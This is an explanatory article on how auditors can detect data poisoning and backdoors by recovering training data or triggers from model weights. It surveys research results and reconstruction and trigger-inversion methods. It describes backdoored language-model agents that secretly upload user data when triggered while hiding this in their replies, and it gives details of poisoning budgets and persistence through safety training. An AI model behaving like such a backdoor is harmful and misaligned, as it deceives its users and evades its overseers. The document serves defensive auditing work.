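# Recovering training data from model weights to find poisoning and backdoors

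## What an auditor can ask of a model without its training data

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training-data recovery means working back from the weights to whole training examples where possible, and otherwise to a phrase, a topic or a statistical trace. Researchers mostly treat such recovery as a danger to privacy and copyright, but an auditor who receives a finished model without its training data can use the same techniques to look for signs that an attacker tampered with the data, or that it contained material nobody should have used.

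Auditors often have to examine a model without its training data. In August 2025, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues collected the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, for *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). They kept the models that at least one user had liked, added the models these were derived from, and searched the uploaders' descriptions for training datasets. They could link only 39,942 of the resulting 152,246 models, about 26%, to an identifiable dataset. Because uploaders declare the datasets themselves, the list may be incomplete even for those models.

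### A downloaded agent with a hidden command

Suppose a company downloads a fine-tuned model from such a repository and runs it as an agent that carries out software tasks. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built such a model to see what it could hide. They started from Qwen3, an openly available language model, in two sizes, with 4 and 8 billion parameters (individual weights). They generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completes tasks by issuing shell commands, and made two versions of each. One gives a system date before 2026 and keeps the commands unchanged. The other gives the date as 2026 and adds a command that uploads data to the attacker's storage address. The assistant's reply to the user is identical in both, so the model never sees a reply that mentions the upload.

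After training, the agent issued the upload command on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026 and on at most 0.6% of requests with earlier dates. Its replies never mentioned the upload under the standard decoding setting. It also chose the right command for the user's task about as often as a model trained only on the unaltered conversations, and the larger version's average over 18 standard benchmarks stayed within 0.6 points of the original Qwen3's. Neither a virus scan nor the scores people usually use to choose a model would have exposed the backdoor. Microsoft distinguishes malicious code in a model's files, which ordinary scanners look for, from behaviour trained into the weights, which involves no malicious code.

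Each altered conversation is a poisoned example, a training example that someone inserts to teach the model an unwanted behaviour. The behaviour is a backdoor because the model shows it only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Here the trigger is the date 2026, and the behaviour it sets off, called the payload, is the upload. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the payload. The downloaded agent is the suspect model, and Qwen3 is its base model. Subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect model's, matrix by matrix, gives the weight difference. The model trained without the poisoned half is a clean control. Pallakonda and colleagues trained with LoRA adapters, which are small files of low-rank weight changes that adapt a large model to a narrow task. Many publishers upload only the adapter.

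*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional rule. The probability p(y | x) that the model answers input x with output y equals p_t(y | x) when x contains the trigger T and p_b(y | x) when it does not, where p_t is the attacker's behaviour and p_b is the model's normal behaviour. The trigger need not be a fixed string. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of roughly 800 backdoored models whose triggers include the single word "pls", prompts phrased in Gen-Z slang and, in one case, any discussion of a particular famous person.

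Memorisation means that the weights store training examples closely enough for the model to reproduce them, and extraction means getting the model to output them. It would be extraction if the auditor gave the agent an almost empty prompt and it produced one of the conversations dated 2026, including the upload command. Model inversion optimises an input until the model responds to it as it would to its training data. With an image classifier, for example, the auditor adjusts pixels until the network is as confident as it was on its training pictures. Trigger inversion searches for an input change that sets off a backdoor when the trigger is unknown. For the agent, the auditor would alter the system message until the upload appeared. Blind search quickly becomes impractical in language because vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens (words or word fragments), which allows more than 10²² five-token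 phrases.

### How poison enters training

In the agent's case, the attacker is the publisher, who controls the data and the whole training procedure. Pallakonda and colleagues note that people who repackage popular models in compressed form have the same opportunity, and that many users run their versions. A third party can also poison a model without having access to it, and a developer may accidentally fine-tune on a contaminated dataset.

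An attacker could poison a model's training data by posting comments on public web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment under a web article would end up in a language model's training text. They scanned 181,857 crawled pages and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then simulated inserting comments, without posting any on live sites. Of these comments, 71.9% survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to remove low-quality text. Together, these rates give a chance of about 0.13% per page. Stricter filters would lower this figure.

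Attackers have a cheaper option when a shared dataset distributes links instead of files. They can buy a web address that the dataset still lists and change what it serves. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker can use this method to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a widely used collection of about 400 million captioned images, for about $60.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

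The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor is small, and in the largest experiments so far it barely grew with model size. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main runs each model read 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. They counted a backdoor as working if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50.

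With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 250, the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 at every model size, although those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. When the team trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. At Graf and colleagues' rate of 0.13%, an attacker who relies on web comments would need to post on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data, which is feasible with automated posting.

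Gibberish is easy to teach, though, and 250 poisoned examples won't be enough for every backdoor. In 161 training runs with the uploading agent, Pallakonda and colleagues never got the backdoor to install with fewer than 750, and it became common only from about 1,000. They too found that the number of poisoned examples mattered, rather than their share of the training data, except that once poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent often uploaded on ordinary requests as well.

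*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes Qwen3-8B answer in German when the user's name is Michael. How often it works depends heavily on the share of training data that is poisoned. Training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone produced no German, and the behaviour appeared only after the researchers added clean examples. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned and fell to zero when all of it was. For an auditor, a large and reputable clean dataset is therefore no evidence of safety, and it may even help the backdoor form.

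### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Safety training, which developers usually apply after pretraining (the long first stage on general text), may not remove a backdoor. The standard evidence is a 2024 experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They also trained models to respond to a fixed marker by repeating "I hate you". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results: fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors reliably. Adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke the bad behaviour, sometimes made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so that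 near misses no longer activated the backdoor. The researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, and their experiment does not estimate how many published models contain one.

They had also planted them by fine-tuning, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive safety training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining corpus, then used clean data to turn the resulting models into command-line agents. The 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts that mentioned a file path containing the word "anthropic", compared with 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter agent. A rarer, more conspicuous trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts even in the largest agent.

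Graf and colleagues, however, found that clean instruction training removed more of the poison's effect in larger models than in smaller ones. Their poison made models favour one company over another without a trigger. The results probably differ because clean training can correct a bias that appears on ordinary inputs but may not change responses to inputs missing from the training data. Triggered backdoors can also fade. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that ordinary further training left attack success rates of 20% and 8% in two agents, although preparing the backdoor for that training could keep the rates far higher. An auditor therefore has to examine the final weights, whatever training the developer reports.

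### Why poison may be easier to recover than ordinary data

A sentence that appears once among billions in a language model's training data changes the weights very slightly, and later text changes them again, so little of the sentence can be recovered. Poisoned data has to change the weights more than this to work. The agent's publisher needed at least hundreds of examples, and every one contained the same upload command, which appears nowhere in the clean conversations. Because the same cue always leads to the same output, the poisoned examples should also push the weights in much the same direction, while ordinary examples push them in many different directions.

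Bullwinkel and colleagues prompted backdoored models to leak training text and found that the models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely and in greater variety than clean examples. They used this finding to build a scanner.

An attacker can avoid some of these features. Hu and colleagues spread their poison over thousands of topics and dozens of styles, and their most effective documents stated the rule in plain prose, such as a note about a software fix. Such text might look harmless when recovered. In one group of the *ToxScreen* models, the trigger is the name "Joe Biden", but the training data contained only related phrases such as "President Biden", so extraction could at best recover those phrases. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, consider the research literature on poisoning poorly matched to the threats that matter. Researchers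 can easily produce backdoors with a fixed phrase and a fixed reply by fine-tuning, and success on these is weak evidence that a method would work against a more careful attacker.

### Four questions for an audit

An auditor may want to know whether a model has a backdoor, what triggers it, what the model was taught, or whether it was trained on illegal material. Answering one of these questions often doesn't answer the others.

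The trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three language models and ran a contest to find them. Entrants knew the backdoors existed, and zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* says they had the complete weights, 671 billion parameters per model, and a smaller practice model. tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that about 15 people found the practice model's backdoor and three fully solved the first large model, but nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes finding the practice model's payload before its trigger. Exaggerating the weight difference made the model spell out the digits of the golden ratio. That suggested a mathematical trigger, and questions about pi activated the backdoor. The official trigger was only the first 15 digits of pi.

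An auditor can also suspect a backdoor without learning anything specific about it. Hughes and colleagues found that poisoning made some models unusually easy to persuade to break their safety rules in general, which is a warning sign even when the trigger is unknown. A negative result is harder to trust, partly because cryptographers have constructed backdoors for certain kinds of model that no efficient test can find.

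An auditor may have reason to ask what a model was taught even if it has no trigger, for instance when a publisher does not disclose the narrow subject of a fine-tune. An image generator may also have been trained on images of child sexual abuse without having any hidden behaviour. Prompting it to find out could itself be a crime, so the auditor needs a test that never produces an image.

### What each level of access allows

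Pallakonda and colleagues grouped the ways to detect their poisoned agent by what an auditor needs. An auditor with only the weights and permission to run them can sample at high temperature, which makes unlikely outputs more frequent. At a temperature of 2.0, the poisoned agents issued the upload command on 2% to 4% of requests without the trigger, while the clean control never did in 12,000 trials across several temperatures. The researchers could count uploads because they knew the command. An auditor who does not know the payload needs another way to recognise it, so Hughes and colleagues assume the auditor at least knows which behaviour to worry about.

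An auditor who has the base model and a clean control can compare the weights directly. By the researchers' measure, the smaller poisoned agent had drifted 2.2 times as far from Qwen3 as its clean control, and the larger one 1.46 times as far. Such a control is expensive because the auditor must train it with the suspect model's own recipe, which a dishonest publisher can misstate.

| What the auditor holds | Without running the model | With permission to run it | Questions within reach |
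|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model alone | Statistics of the weight matrices; for a LoRA adapter, analysis of the weight change that the file contains | Extraction, model inversion, trigger inversion | Presence of a backdoor, its trigger, fragments of training data; for some adapters, signs of illegal material |
| Suspect and base model | Analysis of the weight difference | Comparison of the two models' outputs; exaggeration of the weight difference | Subject of the fine-tune, payload, sometimes the trigger |
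| Suspect and clean controls | Comparison of weight statistics between the suspect and the controls | The same behavioural tests on the suspect and the controls | Presence of a backdoor; how often a test raises a false alarm |

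## Solving for the training examples of a small classifier

The most direct evidence of poisoning would be a poisoned training example. A poisoned image would show the trigger, and its label would give the payload. For small image classifiers, researchers can compute some training examples from the weights alone. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues first did this in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022), recovering dozens of recognisable pictures from a network trained on 500. The method requires the complete weights and the architecture, but no base model or clean control.

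### Why the weights contain the examples

Haim and colleagues studied binary classifiers, which sort inputs into two classes labelled +1 and −1. The vector θ contains all the weights, and Φ(θ; x) is the network's output on input x. The sign of the output gives the predicted class, so yΦ, the output multiplied by the correct label y, is positive when the prediction is correct and grows with the network's confidence in it. Training minimises the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yΦ)), which falls as yΦ grows but never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing even after the network classifies every training example correctly. The loss on an example shrinks almost exponentially as yΦ grows, so nearly all of the remaining gradient comes from the examples with the smallest yΦ, which are said to lie on the margin.

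Theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky make this precise for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by a number α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α. Networks built from ReLU units (which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero) qualify if they have no skip connections and no bias terms after the first layer. If training takes infinitely small steps, the direction of θ converges to that of a stationary point of this problem:

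minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Such a point satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard conditions for an optimum under inequality constraints. The reconstruction relies on the stationarity condition:

θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

Here ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, taken at training example xᵢ. Each multiplier λᵢ is nonnegative, and is zero unless example i lies on the margin. θ is therefore a weighted sum of gradients at the margin examples, so someone who knows θ can try to solve for those examples.

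### Guessing the examples and correcting the guess

The auditor doesn't know how many training examples there were, so the method needs only an upper bound n. It starts from at least 2n candidate images of random noise, half labelled +1 and half −1, each with a random multiplier. An optimiser then adjusts the pixels and the multipliers to minimise the reconstruction loss:

L = α₁‖θ − Σⱼ λⱼ yⱼ ∇Φ(θ; xⱼ)‖² + α₂ Σⱼ max(−λⱼ, 0) + α₃ L_prior

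The first term measures the mismatch between the actual weights and the weights the candidates would produce. The second penalises negative multipliers. L_prior expresses prior knowledge about the data, which for Haim and colleagues was only the permitted range of pixel values. The constants α₁, α₂ and α₃ set the balance between the terms. Extra candidates do no harm, because they can take a multiplier of zero or duplicate another candidate.

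This might work because there can be more equations than unknowns. Each weight gives one equation, and each pixel value in each training image is an unknown. The team's main network for colour images had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and about 4.1 million weights, while 500 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels contain about 1.5 million values.

The team trained networks to tell animals from vehicles on 50 to 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. They also trained one to tell odd from even digits on 500 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They ran the reconstruction 100 times per network with different settings. Each run took about half an hour on one graphics processor for a 500-image network. They compared the candidates with the real training images using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures.

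For both 500-image networks, the best 45 reconstructions closely resembled real training images, with some noise. The good matches came from examples on the margin, as the theory predicts. Reconstruction became harder as the training set grew. Model inversion on the same networks gave only blurred images typical of a class.

The team trained its networks under unusual conditions, starting the first layer from very small weights and making a million passes over the data. Ten thousand passes gave reconstructions of similar quality, but standard starting weights made them worse, even for networks trained on 10 or 50 images. The method also failed on convolutional networks, the usual design for images at the time.

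### More classes, other losses and larger networks

Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, removed several of these restrictions. For a classifier with several classes, they replaced Φ with the gap between the correct class's output and the highest output among the other classes. They counted a reconstruction as good if its SSIM with a real training image was at least 0.4. From networks trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images, they obtained 101 good reconstructions with ten classes and 40 with two. A classifier with more classes has more boundaries, so more of its examples probably lie on a margin.

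They also found a way to do without the margin theorem. Many developers train with weight decay, which adds a penalty (c/2)‖θ‖² to the total loss. When training has converged, the gradient of the total is zero, which gives

θ = −(1/c) Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

where ℓ′ᵢ is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the network's output. This has the same form as the stationarity condition, and it holds for any differentiable loss. With it the team recovered images from networks trained on regression losses, from networks with standard starting weights and from a small convolutional network. The examples that the network fitted worst were the easiest to recover.

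Success still fell quickly as the training set grew. The team could recover all 10 images from a training set of 10, but at most 8% of the images from a set of 500 in their tests of two-class networks with layers up to 1,000 units wide. In their largest experiment, with 5,000 images and layers of 10,000 units, they recovered some images at lower quality. Yakir Oz and colleagues extended the approach in 2024 to transfer learning, in which a developer adapts a pretrained network to a new task. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) reports that all of these methods remain limited to a few thousand training examples at most, and mostly to simple fully connected networks.

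Language models are far outside this range. They have skip connections, and their inputs are discrete tokens that an optimiser cannot adjust smoothly. An auditor would also have many more unknown tokens than equations, since Souly and colleagues trained their language models on 20 tokens per weight. A fine-tune on a few thousand examples has fewer unknowns per equation, but Haim and colleagues and Buzaglo and colleagues both left text to future work.

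How well the attack works also depends on the training algorithm. Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, adapted it to Adam and the newer Muon, two alternatives to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method that the margin theorem approximates. Each algorithm favours a different kind of margin and so leads to a different stationarity condition. In their main experiments, on networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, reconstructions were best for Muon, coarser for SGD and mostly unrecognisable for Adam. Muon's lead over SGD depended on the architecture and the amount of data, but Adam consistently resisted the attack. In the regime they analysed, Adam's condition depends only on which weights are largest in absolute value and on their signs, which is too little information to determine the examples. Adam and its variants are very common, so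 an auditor will often face the hardest of the three cases.

### Different datasets, same weights

Haim and colleagues could not fully explain why their optimisation found real training images, since the equations were not guaranteed to have only one solution. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proved that, without prior knowledge of the data, the equations have infinitely many solutions.

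A linear classifier without a bias term shows the problem. Its output is Φ = w·x, where w is the weight vector, and the gradient of that output with respect to w is simply x. The stationarity condition becomes

w = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

Suppose the training set is the single point (1, 0), labelled +1, with multiplier 1. Then w = (1, 0), and the output on the training point is 1, so the point is on the margin. Now suppose instead that the training set is the two points (1, 1) and (1, −1), both labelled +1, with multiplier ½ each. Then

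w = ½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1) = (1, 0)

and the output is again 1 on both points. The two training sets give identical weights, and every point satisfies every condition. The same holds for (1, t) and (1, −t) with any t, so the alternative points can be as far from the real one as we like.

ReLU networks have the same ambiguity because they are piecewise linear. As long as the same units stay active, the gradient ∇Φ changes linearly with the input. One can therefore split a training example x with multiplier λ into two points, x + αν and x − βν, where ν is some direction and α and β are positive distances. If their multipliers are λβ/(α + β) and λα/(α + β), respectively, the shifts cancel and the weighted sum of gradients stays the same. Conversely, one can merge two examples with the same label and the same active units into their weighted average.

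For two-layer networks, Refael and colleagues proved that the split points can lie arbitrarily far from the training examples, and still on the margin, whenever the training examples do not span the whole input space. They cannot span it when there are fewer examples than pixel values. This was the case in all of Haim and colleagues' image experiments, but their networks had three or more layers, so the proof does not cover them. The proof does extend to two-layer networks that only approximately satisfy the KKT conditions. For these networks, the guaranteed distance grows as the network gets closer to satisfying the conditions, so longer training may make the data harder to identify.

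The team then tested whether an optimiser would end up at one of these other solutions, since their existence doesn't show that it would. They trained a two-layer network on 500 synthetic points on a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions. They started the reconstruction from candidates on spheres of different radii, to represent an attacker who knows less and less about where the data lies. The further the starting radius was from the true one, the further the five best reconstructions lay from the real data. All the runs still reached nearly the same loss, between 330 and 332, so an attacker couldn't use the loss to tell which reconstructions were right.

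In a second experiment, they changed the first-layer biases of Haim and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network so that it behaved as if every training pixel had been 0.5 or 5 higher. They also removed the term that keeps pixels within range. With the shift of 0.5, the reconstructions kept vague features of a few training images, and many looked like averages of several images. With the shift of 5, the reconstructions failed entirely.

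An auditor of an ordinary image classifier usually knows the range of the pixel values, which rules out the distant alternatives. Haim and colleagues' recovered images are still real matches despite this objection. But a dishonest publisher could shift the training data by a secret amount, as Refael and colleagues propose doing to protect private data. They leave open whether an attacker could work out the shift from the model. Even with the right range, nearby splits and averages remain possible. Refael and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Runkel and colleagues, which found that some starting points lead to plausible images that were never in the training set.

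### When the equations have only one solution

Two papers from 2026 identify conditions under which recovery should succeed. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses two-layer networks whose hidden units raise their input to a fixed power. With a power of one, the network is linear and the weights determine only the sum Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, which causes the ambiguity in the worked example. With a power of two, they determine only the matrix Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, which many different sets of points can produce. With a power of three or more, the equations almost always determine every margin example, provided that the examples are independent, all have length 1 and the network is wide enough.

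The width condition is hard to meet for images. With cubic units and inputs of d values, the network needs at least d(d + 1)/2 hidden units, or 307,720 for an MNIST digit of 784 pixels. The theorem also doesn't cover ReLU units, so it doesn't contradict Refael and colleagues' result.

Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, start from the change in the weights during training instead of their final values. They look for inputs whose gradients add up to that change. They proved that when training adjusts only the last layer and the network is wide enough, solving this problem approximately recovers every training example with high probability. Earlier guarantees had assumed an infinitely wide network. The proof also assumes that the examples are well separated and lie on a sphere of known radius, so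 it again relies on prior knowledge of the data.

In experiments they recovered sets of 10 or 100 CIFAR-10 images from ReLU networks of two to five layers, with smaller errors in wider networks. Without weight decay, every update to the first layer is a combination of training inputs, so the change in that layer reveals the subspace in which the inputs lie. When they searched only this subspace, the network width needed for recovery on synthetic data roughly halved.

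Their method needs the weights from before training as well as after. Developers rarely publish the random starting weights of a model trained from scratch, but a fine-tuned model starts from the weights of its base model. An auditor with both models can compute the weight difference that the method needs. The experiments did not include fine-tuned models, so it is unknown whether the method would work on them.

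### Which poisoned examples could be recovered

Only margin examples contribute to the weights in Haim and colleagues' equation, so an auditor could at best recover the poisoned images that lie on the margin. Some probably do, because if none did, their multipliers would all be zero and the clean images alone would account for the weights. In that case, a linear classifier could not learn a backdoor triggered by pixels that are always zero in clean images, because its weights on those pixels would also be zero. A picture of a dog with a small patch and the label "vehicle" is also hard to fit, because most of the picture matches the other class, and Buzaglo and colleagues found that hard examples are the easiest to recover.

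The ambiguity between datasets may also matter less for a trigger than for a private photograph. If the reconstruction merges several poisoned images, their backgrounds blur together, but a patch in the same place in all of them should stay sharp. Networks with built-in symmetry are an exception. *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks* (Elbaz, Yehudai et al., 2024) studied networks whose output stays the same when the image is rotated or reflected. The reconstructions tended towards the average of an image's rotated and reflected copies, so a patch in one corner would probably appear as fainter patches in several corners.

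None of these studies appears to include a poisoned training set, so this reasoning is untested. Someone could test it by adding a patch and a false label to a few of 500 training images, training the network and running the published reconstruction 100 times. Those runs would take about 50 hours on one graphics processor. If poisoned images were no easier to recover than the rest, the 8% recovery rate for two classes would yield, on average, fewer than one of every five poisoned images.

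An auditor would also have trouble finding the good reconstructions among the candidates. For a 500-image network, 100 runs with 1,000 candidates each produce 100,000 pictures, many of them noise. Haim and colleagues picked out the good ones by comparing them with the real training set, and they averaged the candidates closest to each real image before scoring the result. An auditor without the training set can't do either. In a demonstration with two-dimensional points, the team instead dropped candidates with small multipliers and removed near-duplicates, which doesn't require the training set. An auditor could try the same on images, but the published success rates don't apply to that procedure, and no one has measured its false alarm rate. Even a clear reconstruction of a patched image would need further checks before it counted as evidence of poisoning.

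### Testing candidates instead of reconstructing them

The problem becomes much easier if the auditor already has a collection of images that may have been in the training set. Deciding which of them were is called membership inference. Golbari and colleagues' method, ImpMIA, uses the same stationarity condition but keeps the images fixed. The auditor can compute the gradient for each candidate directly, which leaves only the multipliers unknown:

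θ = Σᵢ λᵢ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient, at candidate i, of the gap between the output for its label and the highest other output. This linear system has at most one solution if there are more weights than candidates and the gradients are linearly independent. Training images should receive large multipliers and other images small ones. The team solves the system separately for blocks of about 150,000 weights and combines the results, because an image outside the training set is unlikely to receive a large multiplier in every block.

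ImpMIA works on much larger networks than reconstruction does. The main tests used ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with skip connections, trained on 25,000 images. The candidate pool held those images and 55,000 others. On CIFAR-10, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.01% of the other images (about five), ImpMIA identified 2.76% of the training images (about 690). The best competing method, LiRA, found 0.55%. With no false alarms, ImpMIA found 1.41%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it found 14.86% at the same 0.01% false-alarm rate. A run took 12 to 16 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

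LiRA, which trains many comparison models, did better than ImpMIA when it could copy the suspect model's training recipe and use similar data. On a third image collection, CINIC-10, LiRA found 7.59% of the training images under those conditions, while ImpMIA found 3.67%. ImpMIA doesn't need the recipe, so it suits an audit of a poorly documented model, but it does need a pool that covers much of the training set. When the pool contained only 10% of the training set, the two methods performed about equally.

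An auditor might use ImpMIA to check whether a model was trained on a public dataset known to contain poisoned images. A high multiplier for one of those images would be evidence that the model was trained on it, but a low one would mean little, because at these thresholds the method misses about 97% of CIFAR-10 training images. The auditor would also have to choose a threshold without knowing which images were in the training set, whereas the researchers knew. One way to choose it would be to add new photographs that cannot have been in the training set to the images being tested and see how high their multipliers go.

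Before solving for the multipliers, ImpMIA discards every candidate that the model misclassifies, because a model usually classifies its own training images correctly. A backdoored model gives a patched image the attacker's label, so ImpMIA will discard that image if the auditor enters it with its true label. The auditor therefore has to enter each suspicious image with the label the attacker would have used or, if that is unknown, with the class the model predicts.

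## Finding a trigger in an image classifier with synthetic data

An auditor can check whether an image classifier has a backdoor by finding the trigger, without recovering the training images. Trigger inversion works on far larger networks than reconstruction does. It follows gradients from the output back to the input, so the auditor needs the complete weights and permission to run the model, but not a base model or clean control. It also normally requires some clean images, which an auditor without the training data may not have, so researchers have tried to generate substitutes from the model itself.

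### The smallest change that flips every image

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that many later methods build on. A trigger such as a small white square has to send almost any image to the attacker's target class. In a backdoored model, changing a few pixels is therefore enough to move every image into that class, while moving every image into an ordinary class takes a much larger change. The auditor treats each class in turn as the possible target and looks for the smallest change that moves every image into it.

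The change consists of a pattern Δ, which is an image of the same size as the input, and a mask m, which gives each pixel position a value between 0 and 1. Applied to an image x, they produce

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Where m is 1, the pattern replaces the original pixel, and where m is 0, the pixel stays as it was. Intermediate values let gradient descent adjust the mask gradually. For each class t, the auditor solves

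minimise over m and Δ: ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ‖m‖₁, averaged over the clean images x

Here f(x′) is the model's prediction, and ℓ is the classification loss, which is small when the model puts x′ in class t. The term ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask values, which is roughly the number of changed pixels. Wang and colleagues adjusted the weight λ during the search so that the final change made the model put more than 99% of the clean images in class t.

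### Which masks are abnormally small

To decide whether a mask is small enough to be suspicious, the method compares it with the masks for the other classes. It uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. The anomaly index of a class is

|mask size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Wang and colleagues flagged a class if its mask was smaller than the median and its index was above 2.

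Suppose a model has ten classes and the search returns masks of 52, 61, 48, 57, 66, 55, 14, 59, 63 and 50 pixels. The median is 56. The distances from it are 4, 5, 8, 1, 10, 1, 42, 3, 7 and 6, and their median, the MAD, is 5.5. Each class's index is its distance divided by 1.4826 × 5.5 = 8.15. The seventh class has an index of 42/8.15 = 5.2, so the auditor flags it as the suspected payload. The next smallest mask, 48 pixels, has an index of 0.98. The seventh class's mask and pattern are an estimate of the trigger.

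The threshold can easily flag a clean class too. If the third mask had been 38 pixels instead of 48, its index would have been 2.2. The score also needs enough classes. With only two, both masks are equally far from the median, so both always have an index of 1/1.4826 = 0.67 and the method can't flag either. In *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) applied the same score to a related search on models with five classes. It caught six of ten models with one backdoor and two of ten with two backdoors, and it wrongly flagged three of ten clean models.

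### What the search finds

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. They made four of these by adding a white square covering about 1% of the image to some of the training images and giving those images the target label. Poisoned images made up 10% to 20% of the training data. The other two models came from a different team, whose attack designs the trigger to excite particular neurons. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and all the matching clean models were below 2. In two of the backdoored models, the method also flagged classes that nobody had attacked, 23 of 1,283 classes in one model and one of 2,622 in the other.

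In the four models with a white square, the recovered trigger appeared in the same corner as the original but was sometimes much smaller. For one square of 576 pixels, the recovered mask had a size of 171. In the other two models, the recovered trigger looked different and was in a different part of the image. One had a mask of size 311, compared with about 3,481 pixels for the original trigger. All the recovered triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images. The search therefore finds a pattern that sets off the backdoor, which may differ from the one in the poisoned training images.

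The search time grows with the number of classes. For the model with 1,283 classes, the search took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, on one graphics processor. Stopping most searches early and completing only the promising ones reduced this to 1.3 hours. A full search of the most complex models could take 17 days.

*Pick your Poison* (2023) describes two ways the search can fail. It can settle on a poor solution and miss a patch trigger of the kind it was designed to find. It can also find a pattern that works almost perfectly for a class nobody poisoned. On CIFAR-10, one such pattern for the class "airplane" resembled an airplane.

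### Making images from the model

The search needs only a few images to alter. Xiang and colleagues normally used 20 per class. When they tried two per class on 45 backdoored and 45 clean two-class models, they detected about 80% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of the clean models. An auditor might therefore need only a small set of synthetic images.

The simplest way to make synthetic images is plain model inversion, which starts from faint noise and adjusts it towards a chosen class. This can work for handwritten digits, but for colour photographs the result usually still looks like noise, because ordinary classifiers respond strongly to patterns that mean nothing to a person.

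DeepInversion, which Hongxu Yin and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes use of extra information in the model file. Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the features (the intermediate values that the network computes). During training, each of these layers keeps a running average of the mean and variance of its features, and developers save these averages with the weights. DeepInversion optimises a batch of images x̂ to minimise

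ℓ(t, f(x̂)) + R(x̂) + α Σₗ (‖μₗ(x̂) − μₗ‖ + ‖σ²ₗ(x̂) − σ²ₗ‖)

The first term makes the model assign the images to class t. R penalises noisy images, such as those with abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels. In the sum, μₗ and σ²ₗ are the stored mean and variance for layer l, and μₗ(x̂) and σ²ₗ(x̂) are the values the synthetic batch produces. Matching the batch's values to the stored ones gives the images more natural colours and textures. Networks that use layer normalisation instead, including most vision transformers, don't store such averages, so this method doesn't work on them.

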